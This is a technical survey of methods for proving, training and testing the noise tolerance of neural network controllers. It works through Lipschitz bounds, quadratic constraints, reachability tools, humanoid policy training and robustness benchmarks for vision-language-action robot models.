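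## Proving noise bounds for a neural network controller

A neural network's response to a measurement error varies with the reading, but the network is a fixed formula, so anyone who has its weights can calculate limits on that response. A proof of noise tolerance combines these limits with a model of the plant. The proof covers every noise sequence within the assumed size, including untested ones.

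### The Lipschitz constant of a network

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. If it is 1.1, a sensor error of 0.1 changes the command by at most 0.11, whatever the reading.

Each layer of a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes each result through a simple function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Neither function has a slope above 1, so a layer cannot amplify a change more than its weights do. Multiplying together the largest amplification of each layer gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

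This bound is easy to compute but usually too high. Take a network with four neurons:

π(y) = 0.3 ReLU(y) − 0.3 ReLU(−y) + 0.8 ReLU(y − 1) − 0.8 ReLU(−y − 1)

The network controller's slope is 0.3 for readings between −1 and 1, and 1.1 beyond that, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.1. The layer-by-layer calculation gives a bound of 2.2, twice the true value. It finds that a change of 0.1 in y changes each neuron by at most 0.1, and that the output layer could turn four such changes into 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.22. The four neurons can't all respond at once, because two respond only to positive readings and the other two only to negative ones. The error multiplies with depth, so if each of five layers overestimates by a factor of two, the bound is 32 times too high.

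Checking which neurons can be active together removes the error. For readings above 1, only the first and third neurons are active, and their weights add up to 1.1. But a network with 100 ReLU neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, note that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

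Practical methods fall between these extremes. Some describe each neuron with an inequality linking its input to its output, then search for the largest amplification that satisfies all the inequalities. This accounts for links between layers that the simple product ignores. An engineer can also restrict the calculation to readings that the loop can produce. For readings within 1, the example's Lipschitz constant is only 0.3. Testing many pairs of inputs is easier still, but it gives a lower bound because it may miss the worst pair.

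### The small-gain test

The small-gain theorem combines the network's Lipschitz constant with the plant's gain. If the network outputs zero for a zero reading, its Lipschitz constant γ also limits the ratio of the command to the reading. Let G be the plant's peak-to-peak gain from command to reading. If γG is below 1, the reading can never exceed

(largest reading that the noise causes without feedback) / (1 − γG).

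The test does not work directly on the running example because the plant is unstable, which makes G infinite. A network that always outputs zero would satisfy a Lipschitz bound of 1.1, and the plant would diverge under that network.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the network into a linear controller and a remainder. The linear controller stabilises the plant, and the test treats the remainder as a small extra component in a stable loop.

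Suppose the command in the running example is u = −π(y), where π is any network that outputs zero for a zero reading and has a slope between 0.3 and 1.1. With 0.7 as the linear part, the remainder is r(y) = 0.7y − π(y). Its slope lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so its size is at most 0.4 times the reading. The loop becomes

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) − 0.7 n(k) + r(y(k)).

Let X be the largest size that x reaches from rest. The reading is then at most X + N, and the remainder at most 0.4(X + N). Noise passing through the linear part moves x by up to 1.4N. The remainder acts as a disturbance, and this loop doubles the largest disturbance. Together,

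X ≤ 1.4N + 2 × 0.4 (X + N),

which gives X ≤ 11N. The linear controller with a gain of 0.7 had a worst case of 1.4N.

Most of this increase comes from the method of proof. At any single step, the network's output is g times the reading, for some g between 0.3 and 1.1. The next state is therefore

x(k+1) = (1.2 − g) x(k) − g n(k),

and its size is at most (1.2 − g)X + gN. If X is above N, this is largest at g = 0.3, where it equals 0.9X + 0.3N. That is greater than X only while X is below 3N, so x can never pass 3N. A constant error brings x as close to 3N as desired if the controller's slope is 0.3, so no smaller bound holds for every network with these slopes.

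The small-gain calculation in effect uses 0.9X + 1.1N instead. The factor 0.9 requires g = 0.3, and the factor 1.1 requires g = 1.1. A network cannot have both values of g at the same reading, but the calculation allows for both because it uses only the largest size of the remainder.

### The 2019 cart-pole study

Wang and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart. The controller was a neural network with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. An adversary could add a bounded error to the measured pole angle at every step, with no time limit.

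The small-gain test could guarantee bounded motion only for errors up to 0.014 degrees. Even that limit was optimistic, because Wang and colleagues had estimated the remainder's Lipschitz constant by sampling, which can miss the largest value.

The paper's own method replaces the Lipschitz constant with ranges. A network verification program calculates the range of possible commands for readings within an assumed range. The method then uses these commands and the noise limit to calculate how large the readings could become. If they could leave the assumed range, it widens the range and repeats the calculation. Once the calculated readings stay within the assumed range, the loop can never leave it. With the pole allowed to move 0.7 degrees, this method tolerated an error of about 0.074 degrees, 5.3 times as large as the small-gain test did.

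The four-neuron network shows why a restricted range helps. If the linear part has a slope of 0.3, the network's slope at zero, the remainder is zero for readings between −1 and 1. The readings stay between −4N and 4N, so for N up to 0.25 the method gives the exact bound of 3N.

The method also works for networks that have no finite Lipschitz constant because their output jumps between fixed levels. It proves that the pole stays within a limit, but not that the pole settles upright.

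Wang and colleagues also looked for harmful noise, to see how close the proven bound was to the true worst case. They chose the sign of each error from the loop's pulse response, as in the worst-case calculation for linear systems. For small errors, this noise moved the pole about as far as the bound allowed, so the bound was tight. For larger errors, it moved the pole less than the bound allowed.

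Tests with random noise greatly underestimated the worst case. With errors of up to 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random noise never moved the pole more than 0.073 degrees, but the designed noise moved it 0.44 degrees by exciting the loop's resonance.

### Quadratic constraints

If v is the network's output in the running example, the slope limits imply

(v − 0.3y)(v − 1.1y) ≤ 0,

because v always lies between 0.3y and 1.1y. Control engineers call this a quadratic constraint. It contains the same information about the network as the limit on the remainder, but it ties the output to the reading at the same moment, including their signs.

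To use it, consider the expression

0.875x² + 1.225n² − (1.2x − v)² + 3.19 (v − 0.3y)(v − 1.1y), with y = x + n.

Some algebra shows that it is never negative, whatever x, n and v are. Its last term is never positive for a permitted network, so the other terms together cannot be negative. Since 1.2x − v is the next state, this means

x(k+1)² ≤ 0.875 x(k)² + 1.225 n(k)².

From rest, x² therefore never exceeds 1.225N²/(1 − 0.875) = 9.8N², and x stays within 3.13N.

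| Proof | Bound on x | Largest N that provably keeps x within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear controller, gain 0.7 | 1.4N | 0.36 |
| Network, small-gain test | 11N | 0.045 |
| Network, quadratic constraint | 3.13N | 0.16 |
| Network, exact worst case for these slopes | 3N | 0.17 |

The command stays within the actuator's limit at all these noise levels. The quadratic constraint and the small-gain test use the same facts about the network, but the quadratic constraint gives a proven noise tolerance more than three times as large.

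In a larger network, each neuron has its own constraint. The output of tanh always lies between 0 and 1 times its input. If the input stays between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0.76 and 1 times the input. Narrower ranges make the proof stronger, but they hold only while the neurons' inputs stay within the assumed limits, so such proofs usually cover only a region around the target.

A computer searches for a weight for each constraint, like the 3.19 above, and for a function that plays the role of x², called a Lyapunov function. For stability, this function must decrease at every step. The search is a linear matrix inequality problem, a standard type of optimisation problem. Zhang, Coulson and Xu write in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* that the problem's size depends mainly on the number of neurons, which is usually much larger than the number of plant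 variables. If the search fails, the loop may still be safe, because the constraints also allow behaviour that the actual network never shows.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates where the plant could be after each successive step. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) includes bounded errors in both the measurements and the plant's motion.

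The calculation starts with a set of possible initial states. Adding every permitted sensor error gives the set of possible readings. The program then finds two linear functions that bound the network's output from above and below for all readings in that set. It combines these functions with the plant equation to find the most extreme next states in several directions, and encloses those states in a simple shape, such as a box, which becomes the starting set for the next step. If none of these shapes overlaps a forbidden region, the plant is safe for the period covered.

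Each enclosure may contain states that the plant cannot reach, and later steps treat them as reachable. Some of these extra states come from the linear functions used to bound the network. The tightest upper line for ReLU is 0.5 too high at zero when inputs range from −1 to 1, but only 0.05 too high when they range from −0.1 to 0.1. A larger set of states therefore produces looser bounds on the network, which produce an even larger set.

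The analysis can also ignore how commands depend on states, as the small-gain test does. In the running example, if the program calculates only the range of possible commands and applies both extremes to every state, its bound on x, starting from rest, is 1.1N after one step, 3.6N after two and 9.4N after three, and keeps growing. If the program tracks how each command depends on its reading, the bounds are 1.1N, 1.29N and 1.46N, and they never exceed 3N. Everett and colleagues use linear functions of the reading for this reason.

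Boxes add their own error when the plant has several variables. A plant that only rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step never moves farther from the target. But a box around a rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the square, so after ten steps the calculated box is 32 times too wide. More flexible shapes reduce this error but take longer to compute.

Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces and analysing each one makes the bounds tighter. In a small piece, many ReLU neurons are always on or always off, so the program can describe them exactly. Everett and colleagues report that, compared with an earlier method, their faster linear method with splitting reduced the excess fivefold and took 150 times less computing time. They also applied the linear method to a system with 270 state variables. However, the number of pieces rises quickly with the number of variables split, and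 halving each of 12 variables gives 4,096 pieces.

A reachability result normally covers a fixed period. It holds indefinitely if a later reachable set fits inside an earlier one, because the sets can then only repeat or shrink. In the running example, the range from −3N to 3N has this property.

### The 2026 ARCH competition

Researchers compare these tools each year in a friendly competition at the ARCH workshop on verifying control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers.

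| Benchmark | Plant state variables | Best result from any tool |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | Verified |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | Verified for all three networks |
| Simple car model | 4 | Verified |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3 | Verified in three variants, violations found in five |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Verified |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Verified for one network, violation found for the other |
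| Aeroplane | 12 | Violation found |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | Verified |
| Four-propeller drone | 12 | Verified |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unresolved |
| Robot navigation | 4 | Verified for both networks |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Verified only for a smaller set of initial states |

There were 23 tasks, counting each variant separately. At least one tool fully verified 14 of them, and in seven the tools found a run that broke the requirement, which also settles whether the requirement holds.

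The networks were small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The full proofs covered between 1 and 20 seconds of operation.

For the drone, the tool CORA finished in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the initial states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of initial positions and speeds was narrowed to a hundredth of its width in each direction.

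The cart-pole task requires 500 control steps in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this frequent interaction makes the enclosures too large. CORA verified the task after the range of each of the four variables was reduced to 40 per cent, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original set. In the docking task, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulations showed no problem, but CORA's calculated set grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach could prove safety only after the range of initial velocities was halved.

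Small differences in the model can reverse a verification result. Three tools verified the single pendulum with a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the command changes continuously, and under that assumption the same network violated the requirement.

The training method also affected how hard a network was to verify. For the navigation task, the organisers supplied one network from ordinary training and another trained on whole sets of possible states. CORA needed 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second.

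These results show what the tools can handle but provide little evidence about noise tolerance, because the benchmarks vary the initial state and then give the network exact measurements. Adding a range of sensor errors at each step, as Everett and colleagues do, would enlarge every set and probably make the difficult tasks harder. The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the returning tools solved essentially the same ones, although JuliaReach became much faster on several.

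### When the plant is uncertain

The proofs so far mostly assume a known plant. In *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, Zhang and Xu instead assume a linear plant whose coefficients each lie within a known interval. One way to prove stability is to check every combination of extreme values with the same Lyapunov function. A plant with two state variables and one command has six coefficients and 64 combinations. With four state variables, there are 20 coefficients and about a million combinations. Zhang and Xu therefore derive simpler conditions that avoid checking every combination, but these can fail when the full check would succeed.

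In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati and Aouf (2026) allow for delays and unmodelled dynamics. They compare the network's loop with a reference loop that has a trusted controller, and calculate how far apart the two outputs can be. In a preprint with the same title, Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2022) assume that the plant consists of a known linear model and an uncertain part that satisfies a quadratic constraint over time.

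The method produces a number γ that limits the difference between the outputs relative to their combined size. A signal's size is the square root of its total energy, which must be finite. If γ is below 1, the difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the size of the reference output. This bound is 22 per cent for γ = 0.1 but 200 per cent for γ = 0.5, which would give little reassurance. The method can include a sensor error that grows with the reading, but it gives no direct bound for additive noise that never stops. Zenati and Aouf demonstrate it on a robot arm and a model of the Apollo lunar lander.

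Zhang, Coulson and Xu use a short recording of states and commands instead of a plant model. They still assume that the plant is linear, the recording contains every state variable, and the errors in it stay within a known energy limit. Many plants could have produced the same recording, and the proof covers all of them.

The example is a pendulum controlled by a network with two 32-neuron layers, using a recording of only three steps. With exact data, the proof guarantees recovery from a region with an area of 1.76. Allowing errors with a total size of about 0.0007 reduces the area to 1.42, a loss of about one fifth. A longer recording might reduce this sensitivity, but the theorem requires the minimum length. The proof allows for errors only in the recording. It shows that the loop is stable when the network receives the exact state, but gives no noise gain for operation with a noisy sensor.

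Zhou and colleagues replace the unknown dynamics of vehicles in a line with a learned model and train a network to act as the Lyapunov function. A verification program searches for states where the function fails to decrease as required. Any it finds go into the training data, and the process repeats until the program finds none.

To carry the proof over to the real vehicles, they add a safety margin for errors in the learned model. They measure these errors on a grid of operating points and use Lipschitz constants to bound how much larger the errors could be between grid points. This requires a bounded operating region and a known Lipschitz constant for the real dynamics. Assuming a known constant is demanding because the dynamics are supposed to be unknown. The grid can also become very large, with 10 billion points for five variables at 100 points each.

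The method scales to long lines of vehicles because identical vehicles can share a proof. For 50 vehicles, training and verification took about 18 minutes, while without sharing, the same procedure exceeded a four-hour limit. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues applied a large, slow disturbance in speed. With the original learned policy, the speed error grew by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. With the verified policy, the largest factor was 0.993.

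### Policies that use camera images

All these proofs need a formula for the network's input. In most of them, the input is the plant's state or a linear function of it, sometimes with a bounded error. A camera image depends on the state too, but also on lighting, surfaces, the lens and everything else in view. No simple equation relates the image to the state, so a reachability program cannot calculate the set of images that a set of states could produce.

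The number of inputs is another obstacle. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, while the ARCH benchmarks have at most 12 inputs. Splitting the input range into pieces is infeasible with 150,000 inputs.

A noise limit for each pixel would not solve the problem, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose every pixel value affects the command equally and each has an error of either N or −N. If the signs are random and independent, the standard deviation of their combined effect on the command is about 390 times smaller than the worst case, which a proof has to cover. A shadow or a slightly moved camera can also change many pixels by far more than the limit. A limit large enough to cover such changes would also allow many images that no camera would record.

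Some robots use one network to estimate positions from the image and a separate controller to act on the estimates. An engineer can then treat the first network as a noisy sensor and prove a bound for the rest of the loop. The proof depends on a limit on the estimation error, and that limit normally comes from tests on a finite set of images. A VLA that turns images directly into actions has no intermediate position estimate to which such a limit could apply.

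## Training controllers to have bounded sensitivity

An engineer can also limit a network's sensitivity while training it, instead of calculating the sensitivity afterwards. A limit built into the network holds for every input, but a training penalty on sensitivity only makes strong reactions less likely.

### Built-in limits and penalties

To limit the network's sensitivity, the training program divides each layer's weights by the largest amplification they can produce. No layer can then amplify a change in its input, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Multiplying the network's output by 5 raises this limit to 5. The limit holds whatever the training data contain, but as with any layer-by-layer bound, the actual sensitivity may be much lower.

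*DAMP* (2026), a training method for walking humanoid robots, instead penalizes the sensitivity of the policy's choice of action to small changes in the state. The penalty is the square of this sensitivity, averaged over states from the robot's training runs. A policy can have a low average and still be very sensitive in a few states, and the penalty does not cover states the robot never visited.

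### The least sensitivity that works

Even a guaranteed limit on the controller's sensitivity does not ensure that the plant stays stable. In the running example, a linear controller with gain g multiplies the offset by 1.2 − g at each step, so the offset shrinks only if g is between 0.2 and 2.2.

The lower limit applies to neural networks too. If a network's Lipschitz constant is L, two offsets that differ by 1 produce commands that differ by at most L. One step later, the offsets differ by at least 1.2 − L. If L is below 0.2, this difference is greater than 1, so the offsets move apart and the controller cannot bring both to the target. At L = 0.15, the controller can only slow the growth. At best, an offset of 0.01 passes 1 after 95 steps, compared with 26 without control.

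At gains just above the threshold, the loop is stable but amplifies constant sensor errors, by a factor of 5 at a gain of 0.25. For this plant, making the controller less sensitive can therefore reduce its noise tolerance.

*CMR* (2026), another paper on humanoid walking, derives a bound on the state error when the policy's sensitivity is at most M. The bound is proportional to M but grows with time as a power of the plant's Lipschitz constant. For the running example with a gain of 0.7, the formula gives nearly 480 times the noise after 26 steps, although the true error never exceeds 1.4 times the noise. The formula uses only the sizes of the commands, so it doesn't account for how they push the plant back towards the target. The derivation also leaves out the state error's effect on the command, and including it would make the bound grow even faster.

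### Copying an expert with noisy measurements

Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy an expert's recorded actions. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave each layer an adjustable limit on its sensitivity and penalised the product of these limits whenever it exceeded a target. The product may still exceed the target after training, but it remains an upper bound on the whole network's sensitivity.

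They tested the policies on four simulated tasks with three kinds of bounded sensor error: random errors, errors from a network trained to change the policy's commands as much as possible, and errors chosen to reduce future reward. The errors were at most 0.10 for the pole on a cart and 0.03 for the other tasks. Each table cell gives the average reward without and then with the Lipschitz limit.

| Task | Lipschitz target | No noise | Random noise | Most harmful noise |
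|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 50 | 3,340 / 3,330 | 2,087 / 2,647 | 889 / 1,094 |
| Two-legged walker | 30 | 4,378 / 4,370 | 4,370 / 4,368 | 1,394 / 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 / 5,313 | 5,244 / 5,313 | 2,348 / 3,548 |
| Pole on a cart | 10 | 483 / 473 | 480 / 474 | 186 / 207 |

Without noise, the limit reduced the reward by at most about 2 per cent. Random noise seriously harmed only the hopper's performance, so most of the benefit was against deliberately harmful errors. Results also varied a lot between runs. For the walker under the most harmful noise, the standard deviation was about 1,600, nearly twice the improvement. Wu and colleagues found that smaller targets often reduced the reward without noise, while very large targets made the policy behave much like an ordinary one.

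They also prove a bound on how much reward the noise can cost. For a policy that picks its actions at random from calculated probabilities, as in the cart task, the bound is

largest reward per step × L × ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest sensor error and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. With L = 10, ε = 0.1 and a typical γ of 0.99, the bound is 10,000 times the largest reward per step. The total discounted reward cannot exceed 100 times that reward, so the bound rules nothing out. The limit on the commands is a real guarantee, but the evidence that it protects the reward comes from the experiments.

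### Humanoid robots

In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The policy sets a target position for each joint, and a simple low-level controller pulls the joint towards it like a spring. One version of the training penalised any sensitivity above 2.0. In simulated walking, this reduced jitter in the commands by 15 per cent and energy use by a third, although the figures varied widely. He and Nakamura report that a limit much below 2.0 makes control unstable, so the robot, like the running example, needs a minimum sensitivity.

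Low sensitivity does not make the robot soft to the touch. For a single joint, the effective stiffness is roughly K(1 − 0.25J), where K is the stiffness of the low-level controller and J is how much the policy's output changes with the joint's position. A completely insensitive policy leaves the stiffness at K. With J = 2, the target moves with the joint, which halves the stiffness. He and Nakamura therefore trained a second version with a penalty on the effective stiffness.

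They tested this second version on the real robot against a policy trained without the penalty. With the penalty, the robot's hand settled in 1.2 seconds instead of 2.4 after a falling 2.5-kilogram weight jerked it. When the robot stepped on foam pads, fluctuations in its body rotation fell by about half. These tests used physical disturbances, so they are only indirect evidence of tolerance to sensor noise. The penalty also covers only the response to joint positions. A policy could still overreact to velocity readings, which caused problems for the drone policy of Eschmann and colleagues.

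Different parts of a robot may also need different limits. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, point out that the legs must react quickly to uneven ground while the upper body stays steady. They limited joint acceleration to 600 radians per second squared in the lower body and 20 in the arms, with similar limits on speed, torque and changes of command. As a motion approaches a limit, the training episode becomes more likely to end early, so the policy loses future reward. In simulation, the arm commands changed at an average rate of 0.65 radians per second, compared with 1.76 for a policy with a Lipschitz penalty. These limits have a clear physical meaning, but the training discourages violations without ruling them out.

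### The cost of a single global limit

Kwak and Hwang (2026) argue in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* that no single Lipschitz constant suits every region of the input space, so a global limit can rule out the best controller.

The earlier four-neuron network has a slope of 0.3 for readings between −1 and 1, and 1.1 outside that range. With exact measurements, it brings the plant from x = 1.5 to 0.95 in one step. A controller with a gain of 0.3 everywhere takes four steps to get below 1, although both respond identically to noise near the target. A global slope limit of 0.3 rules out the network, while a limit of 1.1 allows it but also allows controllers that react strongly to small errors near the target.

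Kwak and Hwang's penalty compares each action with the policy's average action over the states that could have followed the previous state, so the smoothing applies to states the plant can reach. A second penalty discourages sudden changes in the trend of the commands.

The older penalty used for comparison with the new method samples artificial states around the current one. On the simulated hopper, the older penalty cut fast variation in the commands by 84 per cent but lowered the average reward from 2,902 to 2,362. The new method cut the variation by 90 per cent and lowered the reward less, to 2,691. On the walker, the older penalty lowered the reward from 2,654 to 2,179, while the new method raised it to 3,128. The standard deviations were around 1,000, so the reward differences are weak evidence. Both methods are penalties, so these results do not directly measure how much a guaranteed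 global limit on sensitivity would reduce performance.

Smoothing can also improve performance. In a simulated robot-arm task with noisy observations, Kwak and Hwang's method reduced the average positioning error from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres.

### Training with a guaranteed stability margin

Limiting the controller alone cannot ensure stability, so some training methods impose a requirement on the whole loop. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) require a disk margin, which covers gain and phase errors that occur together. In their test, the loop had to remain stable if the gain changed by any factor between 0.70 and 1.43, or if the phase shifted by up to 20 degrees. Military flight control specifications typically require about twice these margins.

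Training alternates between two steps. First, a standard learning algorithm adjusts the controller to increase its reward. The program then uses quadratic constraints to try to prove that the new controller still has the required margin. If the proof fails, the program replaces the controller with a nearby one whose margin it can prove, a step called projection. The controller therefore has a proven margin after every round.

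The test plant was a flexible rod on a moving cart, and the controller could measure only the position of the rod's tip. The maximum reward was 4,000. Networks without the margin requirement scored about 3,000. The network with the guaranteed margin scored about 2,250, which was a quarter less but still 50 per cent more than a linear controller with the same guarantee, which scored about 1,500.

The proof used a simplified model with a rigid rod, so it does not directly cover the flexible rod in the simulation. The runs varied the starting position and speed. A stability margin does not limit how much noise reaches the plant. A companion paper, *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024), comes closer to a noise guarantee by limiting the closed loop's energy gain. On a similar rod and cart, its network again outperformed a linear controller with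 the same guarantee.

Later work has looked for less restrictive proofs. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) replaces the projection with a search for states and disturbances that break the requirement. Training then corrects the controller and its proof function at those points. The method gives no guarantee during training, but a verification program checks the final result. The largest region the method certified was 78 times the size of the one obtained with matrix inequalities.

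### Learning a controller and a Lyapunov function together

In the running example with a gain of 0.7, |x| can serve as the Lyapunov function, the function whose decrease proves stability. If a disturbance pushes the plant by at most D at each step, the next |x| is at most 0.5|x| + D. This is smaller than |x| whenever |x| is above 2D, so the plant keeps approaching the target until it is about 2D away.

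A suitable function is harder to find when there are several state variables, so some methods train one neural network as the Lyapunov function and another as the controller. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) trains both networks on whole regions of states instead of single points, and splits regions where the proof is difficult.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, require the Lyapunov function to decrease under every permitted disturbance, except in a small region around the target. Training starts from a linear controller and penalises any failure to decrease at sampled states. A verification program then divides the state space into boxes and checks each one. Both networks have built-in Lipschitz limits, which also restrict how sharply the Lyapunov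 function can curve. This gives the program tighter bounds on each box and speeds up the check.

The table gives the share of the chosen state space from which each method guarantees that the plant stays under control.

| Simulated system | Disturbance | Linear controller | Earlier neural method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Torque up to 0.1 newton metres, plus friction | 23% | 29% | 72–75% |
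| Unicycle following a path | Turning rate up to 0.1 per second | 51% | 44% | 62–64% |
| Artificial three-variable system | Input up to 0.1 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 40–42% |
| Pole on a cart | Slight friction | 0.2% | Training did not converge | 5.4% |

Wei and colleagues also verified controllers for a robot arm and for a drone moving in a vertical plane, but only with very small disturbances. The main check took less than a second for the pendulum, more than eight minutes for the drone, which has six state variables, and 9.5 hours for the arm, which has eight.

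All these disturbances act on the plant, while the controller receives exact measurements. A sensor error changes the command by at most the controller's Lipschitz limit times the error, so the result also implies a noise tolerance. For the pendulum, the limit is 38 and the proof covers an extra torque of 0.1 newton metres, so it also covers an angle error of up to 0.1/38 radians, or 0.15 degrees, if friction is the only other disturbance.

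The tolerance is this small partly because Wei and colleagues set the controller's sensitivity limit at or slightly above the linear controller's gain, so that it could act strongly enough. They suggest filtering noisy measurements before passing them to the controller, but a filter adds delay and its own state variables, which the proof does not include.

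## Measuring noise tolerance by testing

Testing requires only a way to run the controller, whereas a proof requires a formula for the network and a model of the plant. Testing therefore also works for policies that use camera images and for policies whose owners keep the weights secret. However, it only estimates noise tolerance under the tested conditions and provides no guarantee for other conditions.

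### Noise-injection curves

In the basic experiment, the tester adds artificial noise to the measurements, runs the controller many times and records how often it meets the requirement. The tester repeats this at increasing noise levels and plots the success rate against noise level. The measured noise tolerance is the level at which the success rate drops below the required rate.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a noise-tolerance acceptance test for policies that a buyer receives as a sealed program. The buyer simulates many combinations of sensor and command noise levels. A run counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, because counting only safety violations would favour a policy that ends every run early and does nothing useful.

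The running example shows how much the test set-up matters. Suppose x has to stay within 0.5 for 100 steps. The worst-case calculation gave a noise tolerance of 0.36. The table shows how often x breaks the requirement when each error is drawn independently and uniformly between −N and N, and when every error is N.

| N | Runs that fail, random noise | Runs that fail, constant error |
|---|---|---|
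| 0.350 | None | None |
| 0.381 | About 1 in 9,000 | All |
| 0.408 | 1.2% | All |
| 0.476 | 43% | All |
| 0.600 | 99% | All |

A tester who used random noise and required 99 per cent success would report a tolerance of about 0.4, although a constant error of that size always causes failure. The result also depends on the length of the run, since at N = 0.408 about 71 per cent of runs would fail if each lasted 10,000 steps instead of 100.

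A measured noise tolerance means little unless the tester also reports the kind of noise, where it entered the loop, how it was correlated in time, and whether it was random or adversarial.

### Tests of vision-language-action models

Most noise tests of VLAs use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with household objects, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and variants under seven kinds of change: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image quality.

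Changes to the camera viewpoint and starting pose reduced success rates the most. The model π0 succeeded in 94.2 per cent of unmodified runs, but in 15.8 per cent with a different viewpoint and 6.6 per cent with a different starting pose. Neither change is measurement noise, because the camera and joint sensors still work correctly.

Fei and colleagues' sensor noise category covers blur, fog and the distortion of textured glass, but not random pixel errors. Success rates under these changes ranged from 12.2 per cent for the model WorldVLA to 79.4 per cent for π0. A second camera on the robot's wrist seems to help, since OpenVLA-OFT scored 76.7 per cent with the wrist camera and 51.4 per cent without it.

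The benchmark also sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four models solved each task, so a plot of success against difficulty does not show noise tolerance.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used fixed noise sizes instead. It tested seven VLAs under 22 perturbations at three strengths, with 200 runs per model at each setting and 93,800 runs in total. The models succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of runs without perturbations and, on average, in 40 to 63 per cent with them. These averages combine sensor noise with delayed commands, reworded instructions and partly covered images. The next table separates some of these perturbations for π0.5 and UniVLA, the models with the best and worst averages.

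| Perturbation | Sizes tested | π0.5 (97% without) | UniVLA (79% without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | 1, 3, 5% of the range | 74, 72, 70% | 57, 51, 35% |
| Noise in joint angles | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 radians | 76, 74, 73% | 55, 51, 48% |
| Noise in hand position and angle | 1, 3, 5 cm and 5, 10, 15° | 69, 48, 31% | 47, 24, 11% |
| Camera moved | Up to 1, 3, 5 cm and 5, 10, 15° | 69, 46, 32% | 46, 28, 25% |
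| Part of the image covered | 10, 20, 40% | 62, 45, 22% | 28, 18, 8% |

The first three rows are sensor noise in the strict sense, and their sizes are standard deviations. Increasing the pixel noise or joint noise did little further harm to π0.5, while noise in the hand position was about as harmful as moving the camera. Wrong readings also harmed π0.5 more than missing ones. It still succeeded in 70.5 per cent of runs when the test replaced the robot's readings of its own position with zeros.

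The drop of about 20 points at the mildest settings is suspicious. Slight image compression lowered π0.5's success from 97 to 74.5 per cent, and one extra object in the scene lowered it to 75.5 per cent, but with five extra objects success was 93 per cent. Perhaps the perturbed runs differed from the clean ones in some other way, though Chen and colleagues do not explain the pattern. The decline from mild to strong noise is therefore better evidence of the effect of noise than the initial drop. If the requirement were 90 per cent success, one could not tell from these data how much pixel noise π0.5 tolerates.

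The choice of perturbation sizes can also change whether noise or blur appears more harmful. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested π0 under 17 perturbations. Pixel noise with a standard deviation of 27 per cent of the range cut success to 51.4 per cent, while a mild blur left it at 93.7 per cent. In LIBERO-MOR, the strongest pixel noise was only 5 per cent and had little effect, while the strongest motion blur cut the success of the related model π0.5 to 0.5 per cent.

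Guo and colleagues also added errors to the commands, which range from −1 to 1. π0's success rate was 63.5 per cent with random errors of up to 0.04 and 23 per cent with a constant offset of 0.03. The offset is somewhat larger on average, but most of the difference is probably because it pushes the arm the same way at every step, while random errors partly cancel.

One study concludes that commands are the most fragile part of a vision-language-action model (VLA), because noise of 5 per cent of the command range made π0 fail completely. Comparing command noise with image noise as percentages of their ranges is questionable, because an error in any of the robot's seven command values moves it directly, whereas independent errors in many thousands of pixels can average out.

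### What noise-aware training recovers

Guo and colleagues then trained π0 to produce the same actions when they perturbed its inputs and to cope with the most harmful small errors in its commands. During training, they selected input perturbations with a rule that favoured whichever one currently increased the model's error most.

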